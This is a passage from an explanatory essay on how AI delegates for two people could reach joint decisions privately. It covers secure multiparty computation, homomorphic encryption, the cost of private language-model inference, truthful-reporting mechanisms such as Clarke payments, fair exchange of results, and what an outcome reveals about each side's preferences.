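In a larger group, most choices involve only a few delegates. Ana and Ben may need to agree on a day for one meeting, and Ben and Cleo on a day for another. Researchers call this a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each delegate controls one choice, each linked pair has a table that gives a penalty for every combination of their choices, and the goal is to minimise the total penalty.

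Kogan, Tassa and Grinshpoun (2023), in *Privacy preserving solution of DCOPs by mediation*, give the work to a small group of outside servers. The delegates split their cost tables into shares, send one share to each server and can then go offline. (Kogan and colleagues call the servers mediators. Unlike the imagined mediator, each of these sees only shares.)

Their protocol, MD-Max-Sum, runs an existing algorithm called Max-Sum on the shares. Suppose Ana and Ben have these costs:

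| | Ben: Monday | Ben: Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: Monday | 2 | 7 |
| Ana: Tuesday | 6 | 3 |

Ben's link with Cleo adds 5 if he chooses Monday and nothing if he chooses Tuesday. If Ana chooses Monday, Ben's total is 2 + 5 = 7 for Monday and 7 + 0 = 7 for Tuesday, so his lowest total is 7. If she chooses Tuesday, his totals are 6 + 5 = 11 and 3 + 0 = 3, so his lowest is 3. The algorithm passes the pair (7, 3) to Ana's side, adds it to the pairs from her other links, and uses the totals for the messages it passes on. After a fixed number of iterations, each delegate takes the option with the lowest total.

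Additions on shares are free, so nearly all the cost comes from finding minimums. The servers use the formula

min(*a*, *b*) = *b* + [*a* < *b*] × (*a* − *b*)

where the square bracket is 1 if *a* is smaller and 0 otherwise. For the 31-bit numbers that Kogan and colleagues used, one minimum takes 8,655 multiplications in 16 rounds of messages. Five servers in one data centre needed 4.5 milliseconds for it, and thirteen needed 19.3.

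The servers could still learn who is linked to whom by seeing which pairs have a cost table. To hide this, the delegates can add tables full of zeros for pairs that have no link. A table of zeros adds nothing to any of Ana's options, so it never changes her choice, but the servers have to process it like any other table.

Kogan and colleagues stopped each run after 30 minutes. In one test, every delegate had three options and linked delegates had to choose different ones. With all the fake links, the protocol reached the time limit at 85 delegates. This is consistent with the time needed to compute the minimums, since 85 delegates need about 428,000 of them in ten iterations, which takes 32 minutes at 4.5 milliseconds each. Without fake links, the protocol handled 105 delegates. In a harder test, it scheduled meetings of two people into eight time slots. It reached the limit at 15 meetings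 with fake links and handled 23 without them. An older protocol that always finds the best solution handled 19 delegates in the first test and 9 meetings in the second. Max-Sum doesn't guarantee the best solution, and the quality of its solutions fluctuated after about ten iterations.

The protocol assumes semi-honest servers, and any three of the five could pool their shares and read everything. It also reveals slightly more than an ideal mediator would. Each delegate needs to learn only its best option, but at the end it reconstructs the totals for all its options, and those totals depend on other people's costs. Computing a few more minimums on the shares would fix this.

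Some researchers settle for less secrecy. In *Privacy Preserving Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026), agents plan routes together, and each lets the others narrow down its position, but never to fewer than *k* possible places.

### Choosing among 1,000 options

A single choice takes much less work, even from a long list. Suppose Ana's and Ben's delegates each rate 1,000 options with a 32-bit number and use a garbled circuit to find the option with the highest sum. "Exactly one" gates can add almost no work, so only the "both" gates, which engineers call AND gates, need to be counted.

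| Step | AND gates |
|---|---|
| Add the two values for each option | 1,000 × 32 = 32,000 |
| Compare each new total with the best so far | 999 × 32 = 31,968 |
| Keep the higher total | 999 × 32 = 31,968 |
| Keep the winner's number, which takes 10 bits | 999 × 10 = 9,990 |
| Total | 105,926 |

Each gate takes two 16-byte encrypted entries, so the circuit comes to about 3.4 megabytes. Labels and oblivious transfers for the inputs add another megabyte or two. An ordinary 100-megabit connection can carry all this in under a second. Protecting against malicious parties would take more data and computation, but the choice would still require little of either.

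### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption is another way to compute on hidden data. One party encrypts its input, a second computes on the encrypted input without being able to read it, and the first decrypts the result.

In a toy version, Ana's delegate picks a secret number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit, it takes a random multiple of 1,001 and adds a small even number for a 0 or a small odd number for a 1. Both 37 × 1,001 + 7 = 37,044 and 52 × 1,001 + 5 = 52,057 are encryptions of 1. To decrypt, it divides by 1,001 and checks whether the remainder is odd.

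Ben's delegate doesn't know the 1,001, but it can add the two encrypted numbers to get 89,101. Divided by 1,001, this leaves a remainder of 12, which is even and so decrypts to 0, correctly showing that it's false that exactly one of the original bits is 1. The delegate can also multiply the encrypted numbers, which leaves a remainder of 7 × 5 = 35. This is odd and so decrypts to 1, correctly showing that both bits are 1. As with shares, these two gates are enough for any computation.

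However, the remainders grow. If Ben's delegate multiplies the last result by itself, the 35 becomes 1,225, which is more than 1,001, so Ana's delegate finds a remainder of 224 and decrypts a 0 where the answer should be 1. Real schemes use far larger numbers, because anyone could guess 1,001, but they also allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row. A step called bootstrapping then refreshes the encrypted number so that the computation can continue. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one such refresh took 18.8 milliseconds on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

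Their system uses CKKS, a scheme that packs many numbers into one encrypted message and computes on all of them approximately. It can add and multiply but cannot directly divide or compare, so programmers replace those steps with polynomials. These limits also affect planning, so *Relative Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Encrypted Policy Synthesis* (2025) computes a policy on encrypted data with a modified value formula that avoids taking a maximum.

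Homomorphic encryption takes fewer messages than MPC but much more computing. Ben's delegate could combine his data with Ana's encrypted data and send back a result that only Ana's side can read. Ben would depend on Ana's delegate to report the result honestly, and Ana would depend on Ben's delegate to run the agreed computation, unless each side also proves what it did, which takes more computing.

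### Running a language model on hidden data

Ana and Ben might want a language model to read both their files and suggest a plan. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, compared with about 106,000 gates for the choice among 1,000 options. It also has to calculate exponentials, divisions and square roots, which are quick on an ordinary chip but take up most of the time when the data is hidden.

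Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, audited 62 systems that run transformers on hidden data, drawn from papers dated 2022 to July 2026. The largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with conventional protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024 and has stayed there since, while ordinary models have passed a trillion. Two systems ran larger models under easier conditions. One model had 16.4 billion parameters but used only about 2.8 billion per token, and the other had 70 billion but ran with only partial encryption.

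Das and colleagues also project the cost of one token from a fully protected 70-billion-parameter model. The last column below multiplies their projections by 2,000 to cover 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words), a modest length for a deliberation.

| System | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Time per token, 70 billion (projected) | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (two servers, preparation not counted) | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 2.7 days |
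| NEXUS (homomorphic, 32 requests at once) | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 11 days |
| PUMA (three servers) | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 38 days |
| BumbleBee (MPC and homomorphic encryption) | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 190 days |
| NEXUS (one request) | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 330 days |

The figures for 70 billion parameters are extrapolations. Where a paper reported several model sizes, Das and colleagues fitted a curve to them. Where it reported only one large size, they assumed how the time would scale. The lowest figure may be too low, because it assumes that SIGMA's time grows more slowly than the model. If time grew in proportion to model size, 38 seconds at 13 billion parameters would become about 205 seconds at 70 billion. However, newer chips are faster, and a system that stored its intermediate results could do less work for each further token. The table also doesn't rank the systems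 reliably, since the audit found matching test conditions in only one of 1,891 pairs. But no plausible correction would bring these times close to the tens of milliseconds that an unprotected model needs.

Das and colleagues trace the costs to three bottlenecks: preprocessing, bandwidth and batching.

SIGMA is fast because a dealer does some of the work in advance. The dealer picks a random mask for each hidden number and gives each server a key. During the computation, the servers reveal only the number plus its mask, and each applies its key to this sum to get its share of an answer such as "the hidden number is below 10". The servers can use each key only once, like a Beaver triple, and a model needs a huge number of keys. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) improved on SIGMA in *FuseFSS* and ran a model with 7 billion parameters on 64 tokens in 8.9 seconds, but this run used 134 gigabytes of keys.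 For 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project 1.4 terabytes, which would take about 20 minutes to transfer over a fast local network. If every token needs a fresh set, transferring the keys for 2,000 tokens would take about 28 days, ten times as long as the computation. Ana and Ben would also need a dealer they trust, or another protocol to replace the dealer, because anyone who knows the masks can read the masked numbers.

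Bandwidth limits the speed of systems in which servers exchange messages. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project that the servers would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token. A connection of 100 megabits per second would take 24 to 77 minutes to carry the messages for each token, however fast the processors are.

NEXUS avoids most of this traffic, but it achieves its 7.6 minutes per token only by processing 32 requests together, which suits a company with many customers. A model deliberating for Ana and Ben has to finish each token before it can start the next, so it can't fill a batch by itself.

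Homomorphic encryption has become faster since the audit closed, but only on smaller models. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen et al. (2026) ran a model with 8 billion parameters on 128 encrypted tokens in 366 seconds on one H100. You et al. needed 94.5 seconds for a task of the same size on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only reading the input. If the time grew in proportion to the length, eight H100s would take over half an hour to read a 10,000-token contract. Fan, Chen et al. also assume that the server is semi-honest, as do 55 of the 62 systems in the audit.

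### Valuing options locally

Given this overhead, delegates should keep their language models out of the encrypted computation. Ana's delegate can read her files and evaluate each option on its own machine, unencrypted and at normal speed. It then reduces its evaluation to one number per option, and Ben's delegate does the same. Only these numbers enter the joint computation, which takes under a second for 1,000 options. The delegates can plan a joint policy the same way, computing their reward tables locally and running only the planning step on shares.

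In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), a buyer's agent and a seller's agent run a small two-party computation before they negotiate, to check whether the buyer's highest price is at least as high as the seller's lowest. They learn only yes or no, and stop if the answer is no. The check adds 120 milliseconds on high-end devices.

"Locally" has to mean on a machine that the principal trusts. Many delegates run on a model in the cloud, whose provider can read everything they process. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 50 defences for such services and found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without its cooperation. A small model on Ana's own computer avoids the problem but may value her options less accurately. *Maverick* (2026) offers a compromise that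 lets a weak computer leave the large multiplications to a server without revealing the prompt. Its tests used Qwen3-32B and Llama 4, both well above 13 billion parameters. The server returns about 13.8 megabytes per token, which takes 0.12 seconds on a gigabit connection. The method relies on letting the client see all the intermediate results, so it can protect Ana's data from a provider but can't hide Ben's data from Ana.

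Local valuation works less well when the value of an option to Ana depends on something only Ben knows. Suppose plan Y is worth 6 to her if Ben's main supplier is reliable and 1 if it isn't. Her delegate could submit both numbers and let the protocol pick the right one with a hidden lookup, as the robot did. With five such yes-or-no facts, it would have to submit 32 numbers for each option, which is still manageable, but twenty facts would require more than a million.

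The delegates may also miss the best option. For example, Ben may have a van that sits idle on Fridays, and Ana may be about to pay for deliveries. If neither delegate mentions the van or the deliveries, no plan that uses the van will be on the list the protocol chooses from. Someone who read both files would notice the opportunity. The delegates could exchange hints to find such plans, but every hint would reveal some private information.

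For cases like this, the two sides' information has to be combined somewhere. In *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026), several organisations secret-share their models, run all of them on a hidden input under MPC and combine the predictions. This protects both the models and the input, but it is slow because the models again run on shares, and combining finished predictions isn't the same as reasoning over two sets of files. Trusted hardware is much faster. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters runs inside such hardware and answers questions about several parties' records. An answer took about 2 seconds, or 10 to 12 seconds with an added check for leaked information.

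## Whether delegates report truthfully and carry out the result

Dodis and Rabin note in *Cryptography and Game Theory* that secure computation can't stop a party from changing its input. Ben's lie can also be subtler than 0, 0 and 10. If his delegate submits 0, 3 and 9 instead of 1, 6 and 9, the totals become 8 for X, 9 for Y and 11 for Z, and the protocol correctly outputs Z as the winner. Ben gets 9 instead of 6, and Ana gets 2 instead of 6.

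The protocol hides Ana's numbers, so this lie is risky. If her values were 10, 6 and 0, honest reports would still select Y, but the lie would make X win with 10 points against 9 for each of the others, leaving Ben with 1. Unfortunately, the lie is still worth the risk if Ben's delegate knows only that each of Ana's values is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, because it earns Ben an average of 8.7 points, compared with 8.2 for the truth.

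Ana's delegate has a similar incentive to exaggerate. If both delegates exaggerate as much as they can, they report 10, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 10. X and Z then tie, and the delegates must toss a coin again, which is worth 5 to each principal. Honest reports would have given each principal 6.

### Charging for influence

A mechanism can remove the temptation to misreport by charging each side for the harm its report does to the other. The economist Edward Clarke described such payments in 1971. They work only if the delegates can express points in money.

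On her own, Ana would choose X, which is worth 8 to her. Y is worth only 6 to her, so Ben pays her the difference of 2.

| Plan chosen | Worth to Ben | Ben pays | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 8 − 8 = 0 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 4 |
| Z | 9 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 3 |

The lie still gets Ben plan Z, but now leaves him with 3 instead of 4. In every row, Ben ends up with the plan's total value to both sides, minus 8, and he can't influence the 8. So he does best when the plan with the highest total wins, which an honest report achieves. The same argument works whatever Ana's delegate reports, so Ben's delegate doesn't have to guess what hers will report.

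Ben would have had 9 from his favourite and gets 6 from Y, so Ana also pays, giving up 3 and keeping 3. The two payments total 5, and neither Ana nor Ben must receive this money. If Ana received Ben's payment, for example, her delegate would report X as 10 instead of 8. Y would still win, by 12 to 11, but Ben's payment would rise from 2 to 4. The money could go to a charity that neither principal cares about.

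In this case, the payments needed for honest reporting outweigh its benefit. After paying, Ana has 3 and Ben has 4, while a coin toss would have given each of them 5 with no payment. Clarke payments suit larger groups better, where one person's report seldom changes the decision, because people pay only if their report changes it.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 how to keep the money inside the group. Under their rule, a delegate's payment depends on the average effect its report would have on the others, not on what they actually reported. The delegates need to agree on how likely each value is, and honesty is best only if the others are honest too. A principal who already knows her own values may expect to lose by taking part, so Ana and Ben would have to sign up before they know what they will want.

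### The price of being free to refuse

If the parties can refuse once they know their values, some good deals will fail. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a single sale.

Suppose Ana has a bicycle that Ben might buy. Each knows only what it is worth to them. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a known range. The ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense. Both care only about their expected gain in money. Under these conditions, no mechanism can do all of the following:

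- make the sale exactly when the bicycle is worth more to Ben than to Ana
- give each side no reason to lie if the other is honest
- leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part, whatever its value
- manage without money from outside.

If the bicycle is worth $40 to Ana and $70 to Ben, then under Clarke-style payments Ben would pay $40 and Ana would receive $70. Neither could improve their own price by lying, because each price depends only on the other person's report. But someone else would have to supply the missing $30. The theorem implies that no other payment rule removes the problem altogether.

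The loss can be fairly small. If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best mechanism without a subsidy makes the sale only when Ben values the bicycle at least $25 more than Ana does. It still captures about 84% of the possible gains.

Encryption can't recover the other 16%, because the theorem applies even to a perfect mediator. A mediator could replace any negotiation, however elaborate, by asking both delegates for their true values and playing out their strategies for them. If neither delegate had a reason to deviate in the negotiation, neither has a reason to lie to this mediator. So if a negotiation could do better than the theorem allows, a mediator could too, which is impossible. A proof that an input is genuine would prevent lying, but it needs a record to check against, and there is rarely a record of what a bicycle is worth to someone.

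A joint policy covering many decisions can come closer to the ideal. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that a mechanism can ration strong claims when the parties face many similar, independent decisions. If Ben cares strongly about the choice in about three months of the year, his delegate is allowed to claim a strong preference in only three months, so it does best to save those claims for the months that matter to him. The losses shrink towards zero as the number of decisions grows, without any payments between the parties. Ben's delegate could secret-share its reports as before, and the protocol could use the shares to check that the delegate stayed within its ration without revealing which months he cared about.

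### Answers that a liar can correct

Delegates may also use secure computation to learn a fact together, such as whether their records point to the same fraud. *Non-cooperative computation* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2005) studies parties in this position, who want the right answer above all but would also like to be the only ones who have it. Its example is a group of biologists who have each decoded part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence to publish it, but would prefer to publish alone.

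Suppose Ana and Ben each hold a secret yes or no and want to know whether exactly one of them has a yes, a function called exclusive-or. If Ben's delegate reports the opposite of his secret, even a perfect mediator announces the wrong answer. Ben's delegate can recover the correct answer by reversing the announced one, which Ana's delegate believes.

With three parties and a majority vote, the same trick is risky. Suppose Ben's delegate has a yes vote but reports a no, and learns that the majority is "no". That answer is right if the other two both voted no, but if they were split, Ben's true vote would have made it "yes". His delegate can't tell which happened, so lying may leave it without the correct answer.

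For functions of independent yes-or-no inputs, Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that parties have an incentive to report honestly unless the function has one of two flaws. The first is that some party can always reverse the effect of its own lie, as with exclusive-or. The second is that some party may hold an input that settles the answer. For instance, if the question is whether Ana and Ben both have a yes, and Ben has a no, he already knows the answer and can mislead Ana at no loss to himself. Every function that depends on both of two yes-or-no inputs has one of these flaws, so this kind of honesty requires at least three parties or inputs with more than two possible values.

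Payments can also encourage truthful reporting. Arbitrarily small payments are enough when an input settles the answer, because the liar gains so little. If the parties' inputs are correlated, payments can induce truthful reporting for every yes-or-no function. McGrew, Porter and Shoham extended the analysis to parties that also want to protect their own inputs or discover other people's.

All this applies better to shared research than to Ana and Ben's choice of plan. If Ben needs Ana's help to carry out Y, he gains nothing from being the only one who knows that they have agreed on it.

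### Keeping back the last share

Many protocols end with each party holding a share of the result, which the parties must then exchange. A delegate that wants the result only for itself can collect the other shares and withhold its own, without lying. Halpern and Teague's *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004) examines whether self-interested parties would exchange their shares.

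Suppose the delegates send their shares at the same moment, so Ben's message can't affect whether Ana's arrives. If Ana's share arrives, Ben's delegate has the answer whether or not it sent its own share, and sending it only lets Ana have the answer too. So Ben's delegate withholds its share, and Ana's delegate does the same for the same reason.

Adding more rounds doesn't help if everyone knows when the last one is. Nobody has a reason to send anything useful in the last round, so nobody has a reason to earn goodwill in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague proved that no protocol with a known maximum length works for parties with these motives, which rules out all the standard protocols.

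They solved the problem for three or more parties by making the end unpredictable. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, each attempt goes like this:

1. Each delegate secretly tosses a coin that lands heads with a low probability, say one in five.
2. The delegates exchange masked bits, from which each learns only whether the number of heads is odd.
3. If it is odd, each delegate with heads sends its share to the others.
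4. If all three had heads, everyone now has the answer. If only one did, its single share reveals nothing. In that case, or if the number of heads was even, they start again with fresh shares. If a share that should have arrived is missing, they stop for good.

A delegate about to send its share knows that either all three coins were heads or only its own was. With these coins, the chance that all three were heads is only 1 in 17. If Ben's delegate withholds its share, it has that chance of getting the answer alone. Otherwise the others notice and stop, and it never gets the answer. This version is slow, taking 625 steps on average. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) adds that no fixed number of rounds is sure to be enough.

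Halpern and Teague found no such solution for two parties. In 2006 Dov Gordon and Jonathan Katz got around this by adding dummy rounds, in which the delegates receive shares of a fake value. Most rounds are dummies, and the delegates discover whether a round was real only after exchanging shares. If Ben's delegate withholds its share in a dummy round, it learns nothing and Ana's delegate ends the exchange. Suppose the answer is worth 9 to Ben if only he has it, 6 if Ana has it too, and 0 if he doesn't have it. Ben then gains by withholding only if more than two-thirds of the rounds are real, so the designer can easily prevent it by including enough dummy rounds.

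### Replacing the mediator in a game of Chicken

A mediator can also help delegates that have no secrets to combine. Suppose Ana's and Ben's delegates must each decide, at the same moment, whether to push ahead with a project or hold back. Both know the payoffs, which game theorists call the game of Chicken. Ana's payoff comes first:

| | Ben holds back | Ben pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ana holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
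| Ana pushes ahead | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both sides hold back, each would rather have pushed ahead, so that outcome isn't stable. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own move. This game has three such equilibria. In two, one side pushes ahead and the other holds back, with unequal payoffs. In the third, each side tosses its own coin to choose a move, and both get 2.5 on average because they collide a quarter of the time.

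A mediator can improve on this by picking one of three outcomes with equal probability: Ana pushes ahead, Ben pushes ahead, or both hold back. It tells each delegate only its own move. If Ben's delegate is told to push ahead, it knows that Ana will hold back, and it gets 5 by obeying. If it is told to hold back, Ana is equally likely to do either, so it averages (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 by obeying. It would also average (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 by disobeying, so it gains nothing by doing so. Overall, each side averages (5 + 1 + 4)/3 = 10/3. Game theorists call such a scheme a correlated equilibrium.

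Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), replaced this mediator with a conversation:

1. Ana's delegate writes down the three pairs of moves, shuffles them, encrypts every move with its own key and sends Ben's delegate the list.
2. Ben's delegate picks a row at random. It takes Ana's encrypted move from that row and re-encrypts it, which changes how it looks but not what it says, and sends it back.
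3. Ana's delegate decrypts this and has its move. If the move is "hold back", it could have come from either of two rows, so Ana's delegate can't tell what Ben will do.
4. Ana's delegate then opens Ben's column of the list. Ben's delegate reads the move in the row it picked. If this is "hold back", it can't tell what Ana will do either.

Short zero-knowledge proofs show that Ana's delegate encrypted the three agreed pairs and that Ben's delegate returned one of the entries. The whole exchange takes five messages.

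Cryptography can't control the final move. A delegate caught cheating in the conversation can still choose any move in the game, so the other delegate needs a way to punish it. Dodis and colleagues have the other delegate play the move that makes the cheater's best available payoff as low as possible. In Chicken, if Ben's delegate cheated, Ana's would push ahead, and Ben's could then do no better than hold back and get a payoff of 1.

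In some games the punishment would also hurt the punisher, so a cheater may not believe the threat. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (2013), worked out when the threat is credible. For every piece of advice a player might receive, the player's expected payoff from following it must be at least as high as their payoff in their worst Nash equilibrium. Chicken meets this condition, since the expected payoff is 2.5 under the worse advice and the payoff in the worst equilibrium is 1.

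They also constructed infinitely many games that fail this test. Suppose a scheme gives Ben 10 on average but sometimes gives him advice worth only 6, while he gets 8 in the game's only Nash equilibrium. When the bad advice comes, Ben's delegate can show Ana's everything it has seen. Ana's delegate then knows what Ben was told to do, so the scheme breaks down and they play the equilibrium, which gives Ben 8. Giving both sides their advice at the same time doesn't prevent this, because Ben's delegate can still disclose what it has seen afterward.

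*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) gives an earlier positive result for schemes that only choose at random among Nash equilibria, provided no other mixture of those equilibria is better for both sides. In Chicken, the delegates can toss a coin to decide who pushes ahead. Ana's delegate picks a bit and sends a commitment, a short string that fixes the bit without revealing it. Ben's delegate replies with a bit of its own, and Ana's delegate then opens the commitment. If the bits match, Ana pushes ahead; otherwise, Ben does. If one side quits, the other pushes ahead, so quitting is never better than losing the toss.

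This gives an average payoff of 3, compared with 10/3 under the mediator's scheme. For these payoffs, an ordinary coin toss provides most of the improvement over 2.5, and secret advice adds a further third of a point.

### Quitting after seeing the result

The coin toss in Chicken works because the delegates can treat quitting as losing. In other cases quitting has no natural penalty, and one side usually sees the result first. Suppose the delegates use the same toss to choose between X and Z, and agree that if one side disappears, the other will toss a coin of its own. Ana's delegate sees the result before it opens the commitment. If the result is Z, it quits, and Ben's coin then gives Ana X half the time, so overall she gets X three-quarters of the time.

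Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that every such protocol has this weakness to some degree. At each point in a protocol, each delegate has a default answer that it would give if the other side quit. Before any messages, the two defaults are independent, so for a fair coin they match only half the time. By the end they must match, so some of the messages must make a match more likely. A cheater can look at its own default and decide whether to quit before the other side updates its default.

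Cleve turned this into a bound by averaging over a list of possible cheaters, each of whom follows the protocol until quitting. If the protocol has *r* rounds and honest parties always agree, at least one of these cheaters can shift the odds by 1/(8*r* + 2) or more. With ten rounds, that is about 1.2 percentage points. Cleve also described a protocol, based on the majority of many tosses, in which the shift a cheater can cause falls in proportion to 1/√*r*. In 2009, Tal Moran, Moni Naor and Gil Segev found a protocol in which this shift falls in proportion to 1/*r*, the fastest rate the bound allows.

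The unavoidable bias in a coin toss may not matter much if it is small, but it also means that no general method can guarantee that both delegates get the result of every function they might compute. With such a method, they could each submit a random bit, compute the exclusive-or and have a perfectly fair coin. The limit applies whenever at least half of the parties may cheat, and one delegate out of two is already half. Some functions can still be computed with complete fairness. Gordon, Carmit Hazay, Katz and Yehuda Lindell showed in 2008 that two parties can compare numbers from a small range this way, which would be enough if Ana and Ben were choosing only between X and Z.

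With all three plans, quitting gives Ben's delegate a second chance to lie. It can submit honest numbers, learn that Y has won, claim that the connection failed, ask to start again, and then submit 0, 3 and 9 instead. If the delegates allow unlimited restarts, it can keep trying different lies until one works.

### Deposits, gradual release and decoys

For a coin toss between two sides that want opposite results, the simplest remedy is to make the side that quits lose. Chung, Guo and colleagues point out in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* that the original coin-toss protocol aimed only for this weaker kind of fairness. The remedy works less well for Ana and Ben's three plans, because both would lose if they threw away Y.

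Money can replace the missing penalty. Bentov and Kumaresan, in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (2014), use a deposit that the recipient can claim by publishing a particular secret before a deadline. If the deadline passes, the money goes back to the sender. With two delegates and a penalty of $100, it works as follows:

1. The secure computation gives each delegate one share of the result, along with commitments to both shares, so that anyone can check a published share.
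2. Ana's delegate deposits $100, which Ben's can claim by publishing both shares before a late deadline.
3. Ben's delegate deposits $100, which Ana's can claim by publishing her share before an earlier deadline.
4. Ana's delegate publishes her share and collects the $100. Ben's delegate now has both shares and knows the result.
5. Ben's delegate publishes both shares and collects the other $100. Now Ana's delegate knows the result too, and nobody has gained or lost money.

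If Ben's delegate disappears after step 4, Ana keeps the $100 she has claimed and gets her own deposit back. If Ana's delegate never publishes her share, nobody learns anything and both sides get their deposits back. So if one side learns the result, an honest counterpart either learns it too or gets paid. The shares become public on a blockchain, so the delegates should first mask the result with a random number that only the two of them know.

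The penalty has to exceed what a cheater could gain by quitting, and the other side may not know how much that is. *An Extended Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications* (2025) notes that large deposits tie up money and exclude people who can't afford them. Larger groups also need larger deposits. In Bentov and Kumaresan's scheme, one party in a group of ten has to deposit nine times the penalty.

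Sellers of data now use similar arrangements. In *PriME-Deal* (2026), a seller must reveal a decryption key to complete the sale, and a buyer can challenge the seller's conduct on a blockchain, with a penalty deposit at stake. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) lets an AI agent rank encrypted documents. The agent gets the key to the document it selects only if it pays, and that document must match the one it ranked. This partly solves Arrow's disclosure paradox, because the buyer can judge the information before seeing it.

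Gradual release needs no deposits. The delegates encrypt the result and reveal the key to each other one bit at a time. If Ben's delegate quits when it still lacks 40 bits, it has up to 2⁴⁰ keys to try, and Ana's delegate has at most twice as many. Both can finish the search, but the side with the faster computers finishes first. Bentov and Kumaresan also object that the honest side has to do extra work while the cheater goes unpunished. The delegates could instead pay a trusted server that steps in only when someone quits, but they must trust it not to collude with either side.

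The last approach assumes that the parties are self-interested and not out to cause harm. In 2011, Gilad Asharov, Ran Canetti and Carmit Hazay found a function and a set of preferences for which no fair protocol could give the correct answer more than half the time. Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players* (2012), replied that parties with those preferences had no reason to compute the function. When the parties do gain from the computation, decoys can work as they do for secret sharing. The true result appears in a random round, and a delegate that quits early will probably leave with a false one. This depends on knowing what the other side wants. If Ben would give up the result to stop Ana from getting it, decoys won't deter his delegate.

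### Binding the delegates to the result

Even when both delegates report honestly and learn the result, they have to act on it. In Chicken, the coin toss is self-enforcing because once Ana is going to push ahead, Ben does best by holding back. Plan Y isn't self-enforcing. If Ben can start on Z alone and leave Ana no choice but to follow, he gets 9 instead of 6, so a penalty for breaking the agreement would have to exceed 3 points to deter him.

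A deposit could cover this, but somebody has to decide when Ben forfeits it. A program can check whether a published share matches a commitment, but not whether Ben is working on Y or deliberately doing it badly. Ana and Ben need an inspector, an arbitrator or a court to judge that, and whoever does may have to see some of the data that the protocol kept hidden.

Digital actions are easier to enforce because the computation can carry them out itself. Suppose the project's money is in an account that requires a digital signature for every payment. The delegates can secret-share the signing key so neither can sign alone. The protocol then produces a signed order to pay for plan Y instead of the letter Y. Ben can still refuse to help with Y, but he can't spend the money on Z.

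A joint policy also gives both sides something to lose. If Ben starts on Z in March, Ana's delegate can stop cooperating for the rest of the year. This threat deters Ben only while the remaining months of cooperation are worth more than 3 points to him, so it is weakest near the end. If both sides know that the policy ends in December, the threat is worthless that month, and cooperation can unravel backwards from there, as in a protocol with a known last round. Ana and Ben should therefore keep a deposit or an enforceable contract in place through the final month, or leave the end date open.

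## What the outcome reveals, and how long the secret lasts

Even a perfect protocol gives Ben's delegate the letter Y, and that letter carries information about Ana. Ben's report put Z 3 points ahead of Y, and Y won anyway, so Ana must value Y at least 3 points more than Z. Ben's report put Y 5 points ahead of X, so Ana can value X at most 5 points more than Y. (Suppose that Y wins all ties, and that Z wins a tie with X.)

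Ana's three ratings could have been any of 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 combinations. If she rates Y at 6, for example, Z can be anything from 0 to 3 and X anything from 0 to 10, which makes 4 × 11 = 44 combinations. Adding up the combinations for each rating of Y from 3 to 10 gives 9 + 20 + 33 + 44 + 55 + 66 + 77 + 88 = 392. (If Y is rated below 3, no rating for Z is possible.) If Ben's delegate considered all 1,331 combinations equally likely, it has learned log₂(1,331/392), or about 1.8 bits, slightly less than the answers to two yes-or-no questions.

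The other two results would have revealed very different amounts:

| Winner | Combinations still possible | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|
| X | 14 | 6.6 |
| Y | 392 | 1.8 |
| Z | 925 | 0.5 |

X can win against Ben's ratings of 1, 6 and 9 only if Ana rates X at 9 or 10, Y at 4 or less and Z at 0 or 1. If X wins, Ben's side will know her ratings almost exactly. So Ana reveals the most when she feels strongly enough to overrule Ben, which may be when she wants to keep her feelings private.

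Payments can reveal more than the choice itself. Ben's Clarke payment of 2 was the difference between the values Ana places on her favourite plan and on Y. His delegate therefore knows that her favourite is X and that she values it exactly 2 points more than Y, which leaves only 21 possible combinations. The payment gives Ben's delegate a reason to report truthfully, but it also raises what the delegate learns from 1.8 bits to 6.

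### Learning more from each decision

If the same three plans come up every month and Ana's ratings stay at 8, 6 and 2, Ben's delegate can change its report each time to test a guess about her ratings.

| Decision | Ben's report for X, Y, Z | Winner | What his delegate learns about Ana | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 6, 9 | Y | Y is at least 3 above Z, and X at most 5 above Y | 392 |
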